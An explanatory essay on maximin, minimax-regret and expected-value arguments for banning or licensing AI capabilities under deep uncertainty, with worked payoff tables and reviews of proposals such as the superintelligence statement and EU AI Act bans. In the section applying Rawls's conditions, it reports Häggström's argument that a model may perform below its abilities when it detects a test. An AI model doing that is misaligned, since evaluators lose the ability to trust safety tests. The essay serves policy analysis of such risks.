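# Maximin and Minimax-Regret Arguments for Banning Capabilities under Deep Uncertainty

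## Capability bans and decisions without reliable probabilities

A capability ban forbids developing or using a stated ability of a technology, regardless of the costs and benefits in a given case. In most regulation of hazardous technology, an authority estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, weighs it against the benefits, and then permits, restricts or refuses the technology. American federal agencies do this through benefit-cost analysis, in which a regulation passes only if its benefits exceed its costs, as Phillips-Robins explains in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022). Under a ban, a developer who could show that a particular system would do far more good than harm would still not get permission.

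People defend capability bans on several grounds. Some hold that certain acts are wrong regardless of their consequences, and others distrust the officials or companies who would weigh the harms against the benefits. Another argument, from decision theory, starts from the claim that nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. Without a probability, nobody can calculate an expected harm to compare with the benefits, so the choice has to rest on a rule that doesn't use probabilities. The two best-known rules of this kind, maximin and minimax regret, compare options by their worst cases. People now apply the argument mainly to artificial intelligence, though scholars have reasoned in the same way about climate change, nuclear energy and genetically modified food.

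### Bans on AI, proposed and enacted

The shortest of the current proposals is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task. They want it to last until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Neither condition mentions the size of the benefits, so this conditional ban would stand until both were met, however much superintelligence promised. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute argued that AI tools could still help to solve humanity's most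 pressing problems, so it objects to superintelligence, not to AI in general. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, and its two conditions had not changed.

A month before that launch, two other non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, had presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories, who include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, urge governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". This definition describes a categorical ban, but the campaign endorses no particular line and offers only examples, some of which contain exceptions. One would bar AI systems that can replicate or significantly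 improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, so systems that someone has authorised could be allowed. Another covers the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, so a controlled release might be allowed. Negotiators could turn either example into a licence, which permits an activity subject to safeguards. By the end of July 2026 the organisers had reported six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty, but no agreement of the kind they had asked for.

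Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited a list of practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images, and inferring people's emotions at work or in schools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These additions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Offenders risk fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines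 until 8 January 2027.

Even these new prohibitions leave the underlying ability legal. Recital 12 of the amending regulation says the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, concludes that "[c]apability alone does not engage the prohibition." A company that puts a system on the market breaks the rule if the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the company has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. For the maker of a general-purpose image generator, the prohibition therefore works much like a licence to sell the system on condition that it has those safeguards.

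Scholars and commentators disagree about how far Article 5 of the EU AI Act departs from weighing harms. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the prohibitions as holding "regardless of the outcome of any assessment of trade-offs". Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, find more weighing in the law. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and on their reading the legislators balanced harms to fundamental rights against the purposes of AI systems when they drew up the list of prohibited practices. Some of the balancing continues when the law is applied. The prohibition on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, so someone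 has to assess each case, and employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

The two accounts are compatible if one separates making a rule from applying it. A legislature can weigh expected harms once, in advance, and conclude that a flat prohibition will do better than thousands of individual assessments. One possible reason is the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn of, in which companies that measure the risk of their own products choose methods that yield a low figure. Such a ban needs no unusual decision rule, but it does require some idea of how probable the harms are.

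### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes each insisted that some uncertainty resists measurement. Knight reserved the word "risk" for quantities that people can measure. Keynes contrasted roulette, where the odds are plain, with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, about which, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". (That passage dates from 1937, though some authors place it in 1921.)

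*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), distinguishes four situations that regulators may face. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each, such as one death per 100,000 people exposed or a 2% chance of catastrophe. Under deep uncertainty, which economists usually call Knightian uncertainty, people can describe the outcomes, at least in part, but have no reliable probabilities for them. Bounded uncertainty lies between the two. Analysts know that a probability is between, for example, 10% and 20%, but not where in that range it falls. A range as narrow as 1.99% to 2% is practically the same as risk, while a range from 1% to 99% gives a regulator almost no information. Ignorance is worse than deep uncertainty because people cannot say what kinds of harm they face or how large the harms might be.

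A reliable probability may be unavailable because the event is new or unrepeatable, so there is no record of past frequencies. The event may also depend on parts of a system that interact in ways nobody can foresee, or on so many factors that any figure would lack grounding. Even then, people can always give a number when asked. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who imagined asking a political scientist for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Elster doubted that anyone would act on the answer.

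AI gives rise to both deep uncertainty and ignorance, and arguments for a ban often fail to distinguish them. Someone who fears that an advanced system will help terrorists make a pathogen faces deep uncertainty, because they can describe the outcome and lack only its probability. The AEI post raises a problem of ignorance, because users adapt large language models to so many purposes that nobody can list all the potential harms in advance. Decision rules that don't use probabilities are of limited help with ignorance because they still require a list of outcomes and some judgement of how bad each one is, which nobody can provide for harms they haven't imagined.

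Research can move a problem from ignorance to deep uncertainty, or from deep uncertainty to risk, which is a reason to wait. The version of Circular A-4 in force until 2023, which guided regulatory analysis by American federal agencies, told them to consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but added that delay has costs too. Sunstein observes that an agency that lacks the information to decide will usually also lack the information to calculate whether waiting is worthwhile.

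Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking", since officials have to choose and their choices imply probabilities whether or not they state them. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom he quotes as opponents, think that attaching probabilities to pandemics, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" misleads everyone. Keynes held a similar view to theirs, but he admitted that practical people have to act as if they had calculated the probabilities. He thought they rely on poor substitutes: they treat the present as a guide to the future, trust that prevailing prices and opinions are sound, or copy the majority. Sunstein gives a current example, the inference that AI will not cause horrific harm because earlier technologies did not.

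### The decision as a table

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the decision maker, and states are the ways the world might be, which the decision maker does not control. Each act combined with each state gives an outcome, and a number called a payoff measures how good or bad it is. The table below shows the acts, states and payoffs for a government deciding what to do about a dangerous AI capability.

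| Option | Capability proves safe | Capability proves catastrophic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ban | 0 | 0 |
| Licence | 60 | −80 |
| Allow | 100 | −900 |

The numbers are invented, and zero represents life without the capability. If the capability proves safe, unrestricted use brings a gain of 100, and a licence brings 60 because safeguards cost money and exclude some uses. If it proves catastrophic, the safeguards contain most but not all of the damage. "Proves catastrophic" means that the capability would cause a catastrophe if people used it freely, which can be true even under a ban, though nobody would then find out.

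Two simplifying assumptions favour the ban, namely that it makes nothing worse than it is now and that it works perfectly. The AEI post objects to arguments that ignore a ban's downsides, because the benefits lost by withholding a technology are also part of the ban's worst case.

The payoffs also have to lie on a cardinal scale, where the distances between numbers are meaningful, as on a thermometer. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding 500 to each, changes no verdict below. But replacing −900 alone with −90,000 would make the catastrophe count a hundred times as much against the gains, even though the ranking of the outcomes would stay the same. If the catastrophe's payoff were infinitely negative, any probability of it above zero would rule out Allow.

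The usual way to decide is by expected value, the sum of an option's payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. Write p for the probability that the capability proves catastrophic, so that 1 − p is the probability that it proves safe. Then:

- Ban: 0
- Licence: 60(1 − p) − 80p = 60 − 140p
- Allow: 100(1 − p) − 900p = 100 − 1,000p

Allow beats Licence as long as 100 − 1,000p is greater than 60 − 140p, which means that p must be below 40/860, or about 4.7%. Licence beats Ban as long as 60 − 140p is above zero, so p must be below 60/140, or about 42.9%. Allow is therefore the best option up to 4.7%, Licence from there to 42.9%, and Ban beyond that. A few sample values show how the ranking shifts:

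| Probability of catastrophe | Ban | Licence | Allow | Best option |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2% | 0 | 57.2 | 80 | Allow |
| 10% | 0 | 46 | 0 | Licence |
| 20% | 0 | 32 | −100 | Licence |
| 50% | 0 | −10 | −400 | Ban |

If the government can only ban the capability or allow it, a ban has an expected value of 0 and allowing it has an expected value of 100 − 1,000p, so the two are equal when p is 10%. Adding the licence as an option raises the probability needed to justify a ban more than fourfold. An argument that compares a ban only with unrestricted use therefore leaves out the alternative that is harder to beat, at least if a licence with safeguards this good is really available.

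Expected value can identify the best option even when p is known only roughly. Suppose analysts agree only that p lies between 5% and 40%. Licence is best throughout that range, so the government doesn't need a more precise estimate. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even reasoning wherever uncertainty has known bounds. In one of his examples, a new technology costs $500 million and has benefits of anywhere from $600 million to $500 billion. Nobody knows how likely each benefit is, but a ban would be a mistake because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. In the table, however, no option is best in both states, since Allow is best if the capability proves safe and Ban is best if it proves catastrophic. If the range for p runs from 1% to 60%, each of the three options is best somewhere within it.

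One traditional remedy, the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat every possibility as equally likely when nothing is known about the probabilities. With two states, p becomes 50% and Ban has the higher expected value. But the result depends on how one counts the states. If we split "proves safe" into "safe because nobody tries to misuse it" and "safe because defences hold", with the same payoffs in both, each of the three states has a probability of one third. Licence then has an expected value of about 13 and beats the ban, although nobody has learned anything about the technology. Sunstein considers the principle essentially arbitrary because people who lack evidence about the probabilities have no evidence that the probabilities are equal.

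If nobody can say whether p is nearer to 1% or to 60%, a government could work with the whole range of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, as theories of imprecise probability do. Or it could leave probabilities out and choose from the payoffs alone, using maximin or minimax regret, the two rules most often used to defend bans. Under maximin, the government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The political philosopher John Rawls defended this rule only for special circumstances. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose largest regret across the states is smallest. Regret in a given state is the difference between the best payoff available in that state and the payoff of the option chosen.

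## The maximin case for a ban

Maximin fits in one line of notation. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s. The decision maker finds the lowest value of u(a, s) for every option, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest:

maxₐ minₛ u(a, s)

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule in the 1930s and 1940s for choosing between statistical procedures. He worked with losses instead of payoffs and looked for the smallest maximum loss, so some authors call it minimax. In the payoff table for a dangerous AI capability, the worst payoffs are 0 for Ban, −80 for Licence and −900 for Allow. A government that follows maximin therefore bans the capability.

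Maximin is attractive when a government has no probabilities to work with. It selects the option with the highest guaranteed payoff, and Ban guarantees 0 in either state. Unlike the principle of insufficient reason, it selects the same option however the states are divided, because splitting a state in two doesn't change any option's worst payoff. The government only has to rank the outcomes, not measure how much worse one is than another.

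But because only the ranking matters, the sizes of the gains and losses make no difference. Suppose the government can only ban or allow the capability, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1 instead of 900, and the gain if the capability proves safe is a million instead of 100. The worst payoff is now 0 under a ban and −1 if the capability is allowed, so maximin still leads to a ban. Sunstein gives a regulatory example in which a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires a ban, which Sunstein thinks is unreasonable if a $10 million loss is not serious.

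A defender of maximin could reply that "large" and "small" mean nothing to someone who can only rank outcomes, a point Sunstein quotes from the economist David Kelsey. But regulators can usually say at least roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. The best-known defences of maximin therefore limit it to cases where the gains and losses meet certain conditions.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

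Rawls discussed maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) because of what he called the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thought the rule reasonable there because the situation has three features:

- **No reliable probabilities.** The person choosing cannot say how likely the outcomes are, or has good reason to discount any estimate.
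- **Little care for further gains.** The person cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- **Unacceptable outcomes.** The rejected options could turn out in ways that one can hardly accept.

Rawls held that these features support maximin best when they occur together, and that it is a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Sunstein compares such cases to a "negative freeroll", a bet in which one can lose but cannot win anything one really wants.

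In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied the conditions to regulation, arguing that society should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold. He imagines a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. Maximin favours B because a slap is better than being shot, and most people would agree. But as Sunstein points out, A might look better if the chance of getting the $100 were known to be 99.99999%.

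Gardiner's example is persuasive partly because an extra $50 matters so little. Suppose that A's good outcome were instead a cure for one's dying child, with everything else unchanged. Maximin would still favour B, because B's worst outcome is still milder, but many parents would choose A. Gardiner therefore needs Rawls's condition about gains and cannot rely on maximin alone.

Gardiner adds his own requirement, that the threat be realistic. Without it, anyone could block any activity by imagining a disaster it might cause. But dismissing a threat as unrealistic requires a rough judgement of its probability, so the principle cannot avoid probabilities entirely.

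He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops plausibly met his conditions. He argued that the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, that the damage could be catastrophic, and that the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable, especially compared with the potential costs of climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his principle matches our intuitions about precaution, even in the central environmental cases, and offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation as a better match.

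The political theorist Jon Elster, writing about nuclear power in 1983, defended maximin under a simpler condition. He argued that if the worst cases can be identified and the options have the same best outcome, it is rational to act as if the worst were bound to happen. This is hard to dispute, because the option with the milder worst case then has just as good a best case. In the payoff table, however, the best outcomes are 0, 60 and 100, so Elster's condition doesn't hold. It would come close to holding if a society without the capability could get nearly the same benefits by other means. The Future of Life Institute makes this kind of claim when it argues for AI tools in place of superintelligence.

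Such claims about substitutes can be wrong. Elster wrote that the doubts about solar, wind and water power were too great for them to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein quotes the remark and asks what implicit probability judgement lay behind it.

### Ruin and recoverable loss

None of this explains why a catastrophe should count so heavily that we stop weighing it against benefits. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base an explanation on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't keep playing to win it back. For humanity, ruin means extinction or something equally final. They accept cost-benefit analysis where harm is local and bounded, and want precaution to be decisive only where harm could spread through a whole system and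 be irreversible.

They reach that conclusion by two routes, neither of which depends on maximin. The first is that someone who keeps accepting small risks of ruin on the same reasoning will eventually be ruined. With a risk of one in 10,000 each time, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

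That conclusion holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. If each exposure carried half the risk of the one before, starting from one in 10,000, the total risk would stay below one in 5,000 however many exposures there were. Whether developers of a technology learn fast enough to reduce the risk this quickly is an empirical question that the mathematics of ruin cannot answer.

The other argument relies on the size of the harm. Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up destruction over time, so permanent destruction counts as infinite. The expected harm is then infinite at any probability above zero, and no finite gain can make up for it.

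But if ruin counts as an infinite loss, the calculation can't rank a ban that might fail against no ban, because both leave some chance of ruin and so both have an infinite expected loss. Taleb and colleagues avoid some absurd results by treating certain risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That is sensible, but they then need, like Gardiner, a threshold below which a threat doesn't count.

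A more modest version of Taleb and colleagues' argument avoids infinities. Society should first exclude every option that could end in ruin, then weigh the costs and benefits of the rest. Taleb and colleagues accept that society can modify an activity to remove the possibility of ruin instead of giving it up. If Licence's loss of 80 in the table is recoverable, the ruin argument excludes Allow but leaves Licence and Ban, and Licence has the higher expected value as long as p is below 42.9%. Maximin excludes Licence too, because its worst outcome is −80 and Ban's is 0.

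### What writers on AI have argued for

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) explicitly applies maximin to AI. The computer scientists behind the blog AI Snake Oil had argued that policymakers should not act on risks as uncertain as extinction from AI. Tokson replies that when a technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers can choose "the policy approach with the best worst-case outcome", and he calls AI a prime example.

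Tokson recommends regulation. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that he describes as a small step in the right direction and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed thirteen days after the article appeared. The bill would have let developers begin training the largest models only if they could fully shut them down, and release them only after taking reasonable care to build in safeguards. Tokson compares regulation with no regulation, and maximin favours regulation in that comparison. If an effective ban is also an option, maximin favours the ban over SB 1047, because regulated models could still cause a catastrophe.

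Tokson's article also contains a better argument for the bill. He thinks experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of its components: that someone builds AI more capable than humans, that its goals diverge from ours, and that it then displaces us as more capable species have displaced others. He cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. With p at 10% in the payoff table, Licence has the highest expected value. So a probability estimate supports the kind of policy Tokson wants, while maximin, followed strictly, would support a more restrictive policy than he proposes.

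Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which requires states to guard against foreseeable threats even when the science is unsettled. They appeal to Sunstein's earlier "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" rather than to maximin. Under this principle, precaution is legitimate when people face a potential catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability. Sunstein asks regulators in such cases to choose the least costly means of achieving their ends, a weaker demand than showing that benefits exceed costs.

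Most of what Druzin and colleagues say is consistent with a licensing system. They describe the duty to protect life in terms of licensing, supervision and practical safety measures, and they leave the form of AI regulation open. In one passage, however, they argue that states should not authorise AI products for the market until developers fully understand the products' potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. Nobody can meet that standard for the most advanced systems, so it would amount to a conditional ban on selling them. They would reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer has to show that a product is safe, but they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle does not yet have enough international support.

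Häggström (2025) comes closer to demanding a ban, though he never appeals to maximin. His *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He concludes that it is morally impermissible to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill us all. He wants the leading companies to stop, and expects this to take "fierce regulation" in the United States, followed by binding international agreements.

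Häggström's case for a conditional ban depends on how likely a catastrophe is. He would accept a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is smaller than the chance that crossing a street sets off a global disaster. A strict follower of maximin could not accept it, because the worst outcome is just as bad at 10⁻³⁰ as at 10%. Häggström judges the present risk from AI to be well into double-digit percentages and says that developers have to show it is small before they deploy a system.

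Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that precaution leads to a ban. *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) considers a principle that forbids policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds only a little risk and may bring considerable benefits, so the principle never forbids it and the decision maker should go ahead. But the whole series of decisions, judged together, may carry enough risk to require caution. The principle doesn't determine whether to judge the decisions separately or together, and she expects politicians, who have thought in the short term about climate change, to judge them separately.

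Her objection applies less directly to maximin, which has no probability threshold. If a single release could lead to extinction, its worst case is as bad as that of the whole series. But the objection does apply to Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic, because extinction may look far-fetched for any one release and credible for fifty. The repetition argument of Taleb and colleagues is a reason to judge the series as a whole. Häggström makes the same point about the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2% for AI development as a whole. If companies instead took a 2% risk with every release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

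### Rawls's conditions applied to advanced AI

Advanced AI arguably meets the condition that there be no reliable probabilities. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Häggström agrees that no reliable estimates exist of the risk from releasing a new model, though he is confident that the risk is high. He also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. Anyone who trusts even that rough range is no longer in deep uncertainty, and Licence has the highest expected value across the whole range on the table's invented payoffs.

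Someone who drops this condition can still give extra weight to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two grounds for doing so. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. Risk avoidance is the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when their probabilities are precise. The article finds risk avoidance the better foundation for the precautionary principle. Under a moderate form of it, bad outcomes count for more than their probability alone warrants, but good outcomes still count, so a ban no longer follows automatically.

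Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but the harms that existing bans target mostly don't. Employers who infer their workers' emotions may do serious wrong, but they don't threaten a society's survival, so Rawls's defence of maximin does little to justify the EU's prohibition of the practice. The condition must also hold for every option the government rejects, including the licence. If safeguards limit the worst case to a loss of 80, against a possible gain of 60, many people would find the gamble unattractive but not intolerable.

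The case against licensing then depends largely on whether safeguards for the most capable systems work. Häggström argues that the tests AI companies run before release cannot provide the assurance a licence would need. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model may meet, a model can perform below its abilities when it detects a test, and testing exposes the testers to the model before anyone has shown it to be safe. If he is right, an authority could license a system that ends in catastrophe, and the licence's worst payoff would fall from −80 towards −900. Rawls's condition would then count against the licence as well as unrestricted use, whereas if he is wrong, it excludes only unrestricted use.

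The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. People who support AI development expect large improvements in health, safety and wealth, and Vredenburgh also mentions better public services and the management of scarce resources. A patient whose disease might become curable has good reason to care about gains above the guaranteed minimum of life with the disease. In the earlier article *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein warns that regulation may also prevent "miracles", extremely large benefits of low or unknown probability, which he sees as a possible mirror image of the worst case.

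One way to make the condition easier to meet is to ban less. A ban on superintelligence alone gives up only what superintelligence would add to other AI, and if that added little, people could fairly say they cared little about losing it. But those who most want superintelligence expect it to do what ordinary AI tools cannot. Another way is to read the condition as a comparison, so that even a large gain can meet it if the gain is small relative to the possible loss. Gardiner partly reads it this way when he calls the cost of cutting emissions manageable relative to the damage from climate change.

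### Is the argument trivial?

Sunstein objects that where Rawls's conditions hold, the argument for maximin is trivial. If a society can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1, it should obviously do so, and nobody needs a decision theory to see that. In real disputes, precautions require large sacrifices. Removing the worst cases of climate change would almost certainly mean much higher energy prices, with more poverty and unemployment, and removing the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains. If the condition about gains fails, Rawls's defence no longer applies, and a defender of maximin needs a different argument.

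He also points out that a society following maximin could spend all its money on catastrophes of unknown probability and have none left for a hazard that is almost certain to strike. Suppose it faces twenty such catastrophes and twenty lesser but still very bad hazards whose probabilities run up to 90%, and each is expensive to remove. Under maximin, it spends on the catastrophes first.

The best reply in defense of a ban is that extinction would destroy the benefits of AI, such as a cure for cancer, along with everything else. Someone who gambles on advanced AI therefore risks everything people already have, and all the good that later generations might have had, for a gain that can be enormous by ordinary standards and still small compared with the loss. On this view, Sunstein's trivial and unsupported cases leave out a third kind between them, in which a precaution sacrifices a great deal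 but prevents a loss many times greater.

Sunstein's own proposal allows for this reply. He suggests that regulators who lack probabilities ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by following maximin. This crude cost-benefit analysis requires only a rough idea of the sizes of the payoffs. Where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he accepts strong protective measures against possible catastrophes, including those from AI, even at the risk of taking too many precautions.

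However, maximin ignores the ratio of loss to gain, so a reply that relies on this ratio is no longer a maximin argument. The ratio does matter for expected value. If Allow brings a gain G when the capability proves safe and a loss L when it proves catastrophic, which has probability p, its expected value is G(1 − p) − Lp. This falls below zero once p exceeds G/(G + L). With a loss 9 times the gain, as in the table, a ban beats unrestricted use when p is above 10%. With a loss 99 times the gain the threshold is 1%, and with a loss 9,999 times the gain it is 0.01%. A government may be unable to say whether p is 5% or 50% and still be confident that it is above 0.01%. The reply therefore succeeds if the loss is great enough, but it still requires some information about p, though less than it would with a smaller loss.

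The size of the ratio is open to dispute. Someone who counts the lives of all future generations will consider extinction a very large loss, but may also believe that advanced AI would vastly improve those lives or protect them from other dangers. Aaronson accepts his 2% partly because he hopes that AI would save humanity from other threats. As the gain grows along with the loss, the threshold rises again.

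The ban is again harder to justify against the licence. The licence's possible loss of 80 is only a third larger than its possible gain of 60, so the fact that extinction destroys everything gives no reason to prefer a ban to a licence that prevents extinction. Sunstein cites experiments in which people face a similar choice about distributing income. Most participants reject maximising either the average or the minimum alone, and instead choose the highest average that leaves nobody below a decent floor. A government that reasoned this way about AI, and set its floor at a loss of 100, would forbid unrestricted use and then have to choose between Licence and Ban on grounds other than their worst payoffs.

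## The minimax-regret case, and when it stops short of a ban

Maximin takes no account of what a society gives up when it bans a capability that would have been safe. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that does. He was reviewing a book by Wald and objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Write b(s) for the best payoff that any available option offers in state s. The regret of option a in that state is then:

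r(a, s) = b(s) − u(a, s)

Under Savage's rule, minimax regret, the decision maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

minₐ maxₛ r(a, s)

Regret in this rule is a difference between payoffs, so the rule applies even to extinction, which would leave nobody to feel regret. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, explain an option's largest regret as a guarantee. If it is 2, someone who chooses the option, then learns the true state and gets a chance to switch, can never gain more than 2 by switching. Minimax regret is still a worst-case rule, like maximin, but one imagines an adversary who picks the state with the largest regret rather than the lowest payoff.

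The economist Charles Manski has argued for minimax regret in policy since 2004. In his *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in a given state, so an option with a small maximum regret gives a tolerable result whichever state is true. Applying this measure to a ban lets a government compare the benefits it would lose by banning a safe capability with the damage it would suffer by permitting a catastrophic one.

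Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give another reason to prefer regret. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, a planner who looks only at worst outcomes will choose the option that is least bad there, even if the options barely differ in that scenario and differ greatly in all the others. Regret leaves out any loss that all the options share. Suppose a misfortune unrelated to the capability lowers every payoff in the table by 1,000 in the state where the capability proves safe. The worst payoffs become −1,000 for Ban, −940 for Licence and −900 for Allow, so a government that follows maximin now allows the capability, while the regrets stay the same.

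Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the largest regret led to 0.329. The advantage is small, and it was found with equally likely scenarios, whereas a catastrophe and its absence may not be equally likely.

### When the loss exceeds the gain

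Suppose a government can only ban a capability or allow it. Allowing it brings a gain G if it proves safe and a loss L if it proves catastrophic, while a ban brings 0 either way. The government's regret from a ban is G if the capability is safe and 0 otherwise, while its regret from allowing it is L if the capability is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The minimax-regret rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it leads to a ban exactly when L exceeds G.

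Maximizing expected value leads to the same choice when the probability of catastrophe is one half, because allowing the capability then has an expected value of (G − L)/2, which is negative exactly when L exceeds G.

Minimax regret leads the government to ban the capability when the possible loss is 900 and the possible gain is 100. But unlike maximin, it does not lead to a ban when the possible loss is 1 and the possible gain is a million.

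A medical example in Dominitz and Manski (2026), *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, has the same structure. A doctor must either monitor a patient who may be ill or give an aggressive treatment that has side effects but always neutralises the disease. The treatment resembles a ban that works perfectly, since it has a certain cost and removes the danger. If the probability of illness could be anything from 0 to 1, a doctor who minimises the largest regret treats the patient whenever treatment would be the better choice at a probability of one half. (If the doctor can narrow the probability to a range, the midpoint of that range takes the place of one half.)

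One half is a high probability for a catastrophe. At 25%, the top of the range Amodei gave for AI, expected value favours a ban over unrestricted use only if the loss is more than three times the gain. So if the loss is between one and three times the gain, a government that minimised regret would ban a capability that it would allow if it accepted Amodei's range and maximised expected value. A defender of the ban can say that no such estimate deserves trust, but anyone with good evidence that the probability is well below one half ignores that evidence by using minimax regret.

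Minimax regret differs from the principle of insufficient reason, despite their agreement at one half. Minimax regret, like maximin, gives the same verdict however the states are divided, and the agreement at one half no longer holds when there are more than two options.

### A licence as a third option

With the licence included, each option's regret in the running example is its shortfall from the best available payoff, which is 100 if the capability proves safe and 0 if it proves catastrophic.

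| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Licence | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Allow | 0 | 900 | 900 |

A government that follows minimax regret issues the licence. One that maximised expected value at a probability of one half would choose the ban, because the licence would have an expected value of −10.

The ban's largest regret is the entire gain from unrestricted use. To beat it, a licence has to preserve some of that gain and keep the damage in a catastrophe below 100. The size of the catastrophe under unrestricted use doesn't affect this comparison, so changing −900 to −90,000 would leave the licence ahead. This seriously limits the minimax-regret argument for a ban, because a worse uncontrolled catastrophe counts against Allow but counts against the licence only if the safeguards would let much of that damage through.

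The rule can also favour a poor compromise. Suppose burdensome safeguards reduce the licence's gain to 5 if the capability proves safe, while it still loses 80 if the capability proves catastrophic. The licence's largest regret is 95, slightly less than the ban's. Yet the licence does not have the highest expected value at any probability of catastrophe. Allow does better when that probability is below 10%, and Ban does better when it is above 10%. Anderson and Zachary construct a similar case with three options and three scenarios, in which no set of probabilities would justify the option that minimises the largest regret. A government that chose the poor licence could say that it had limited its worst mistake, but it could not name a probability of catastrophe at which the licence was the right choice.

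### Changing the list of options

Now suppose that a legislature rules out unrestricted use. Only Ban and Licence remain, and the best payoff in the safe state falls from 100 to 60. The ban's largest regret falls to 60, while the licence's is still 80. The government therefore switches from a licence to a ban, even though nobody was going to choose Allow, the option that was removed.

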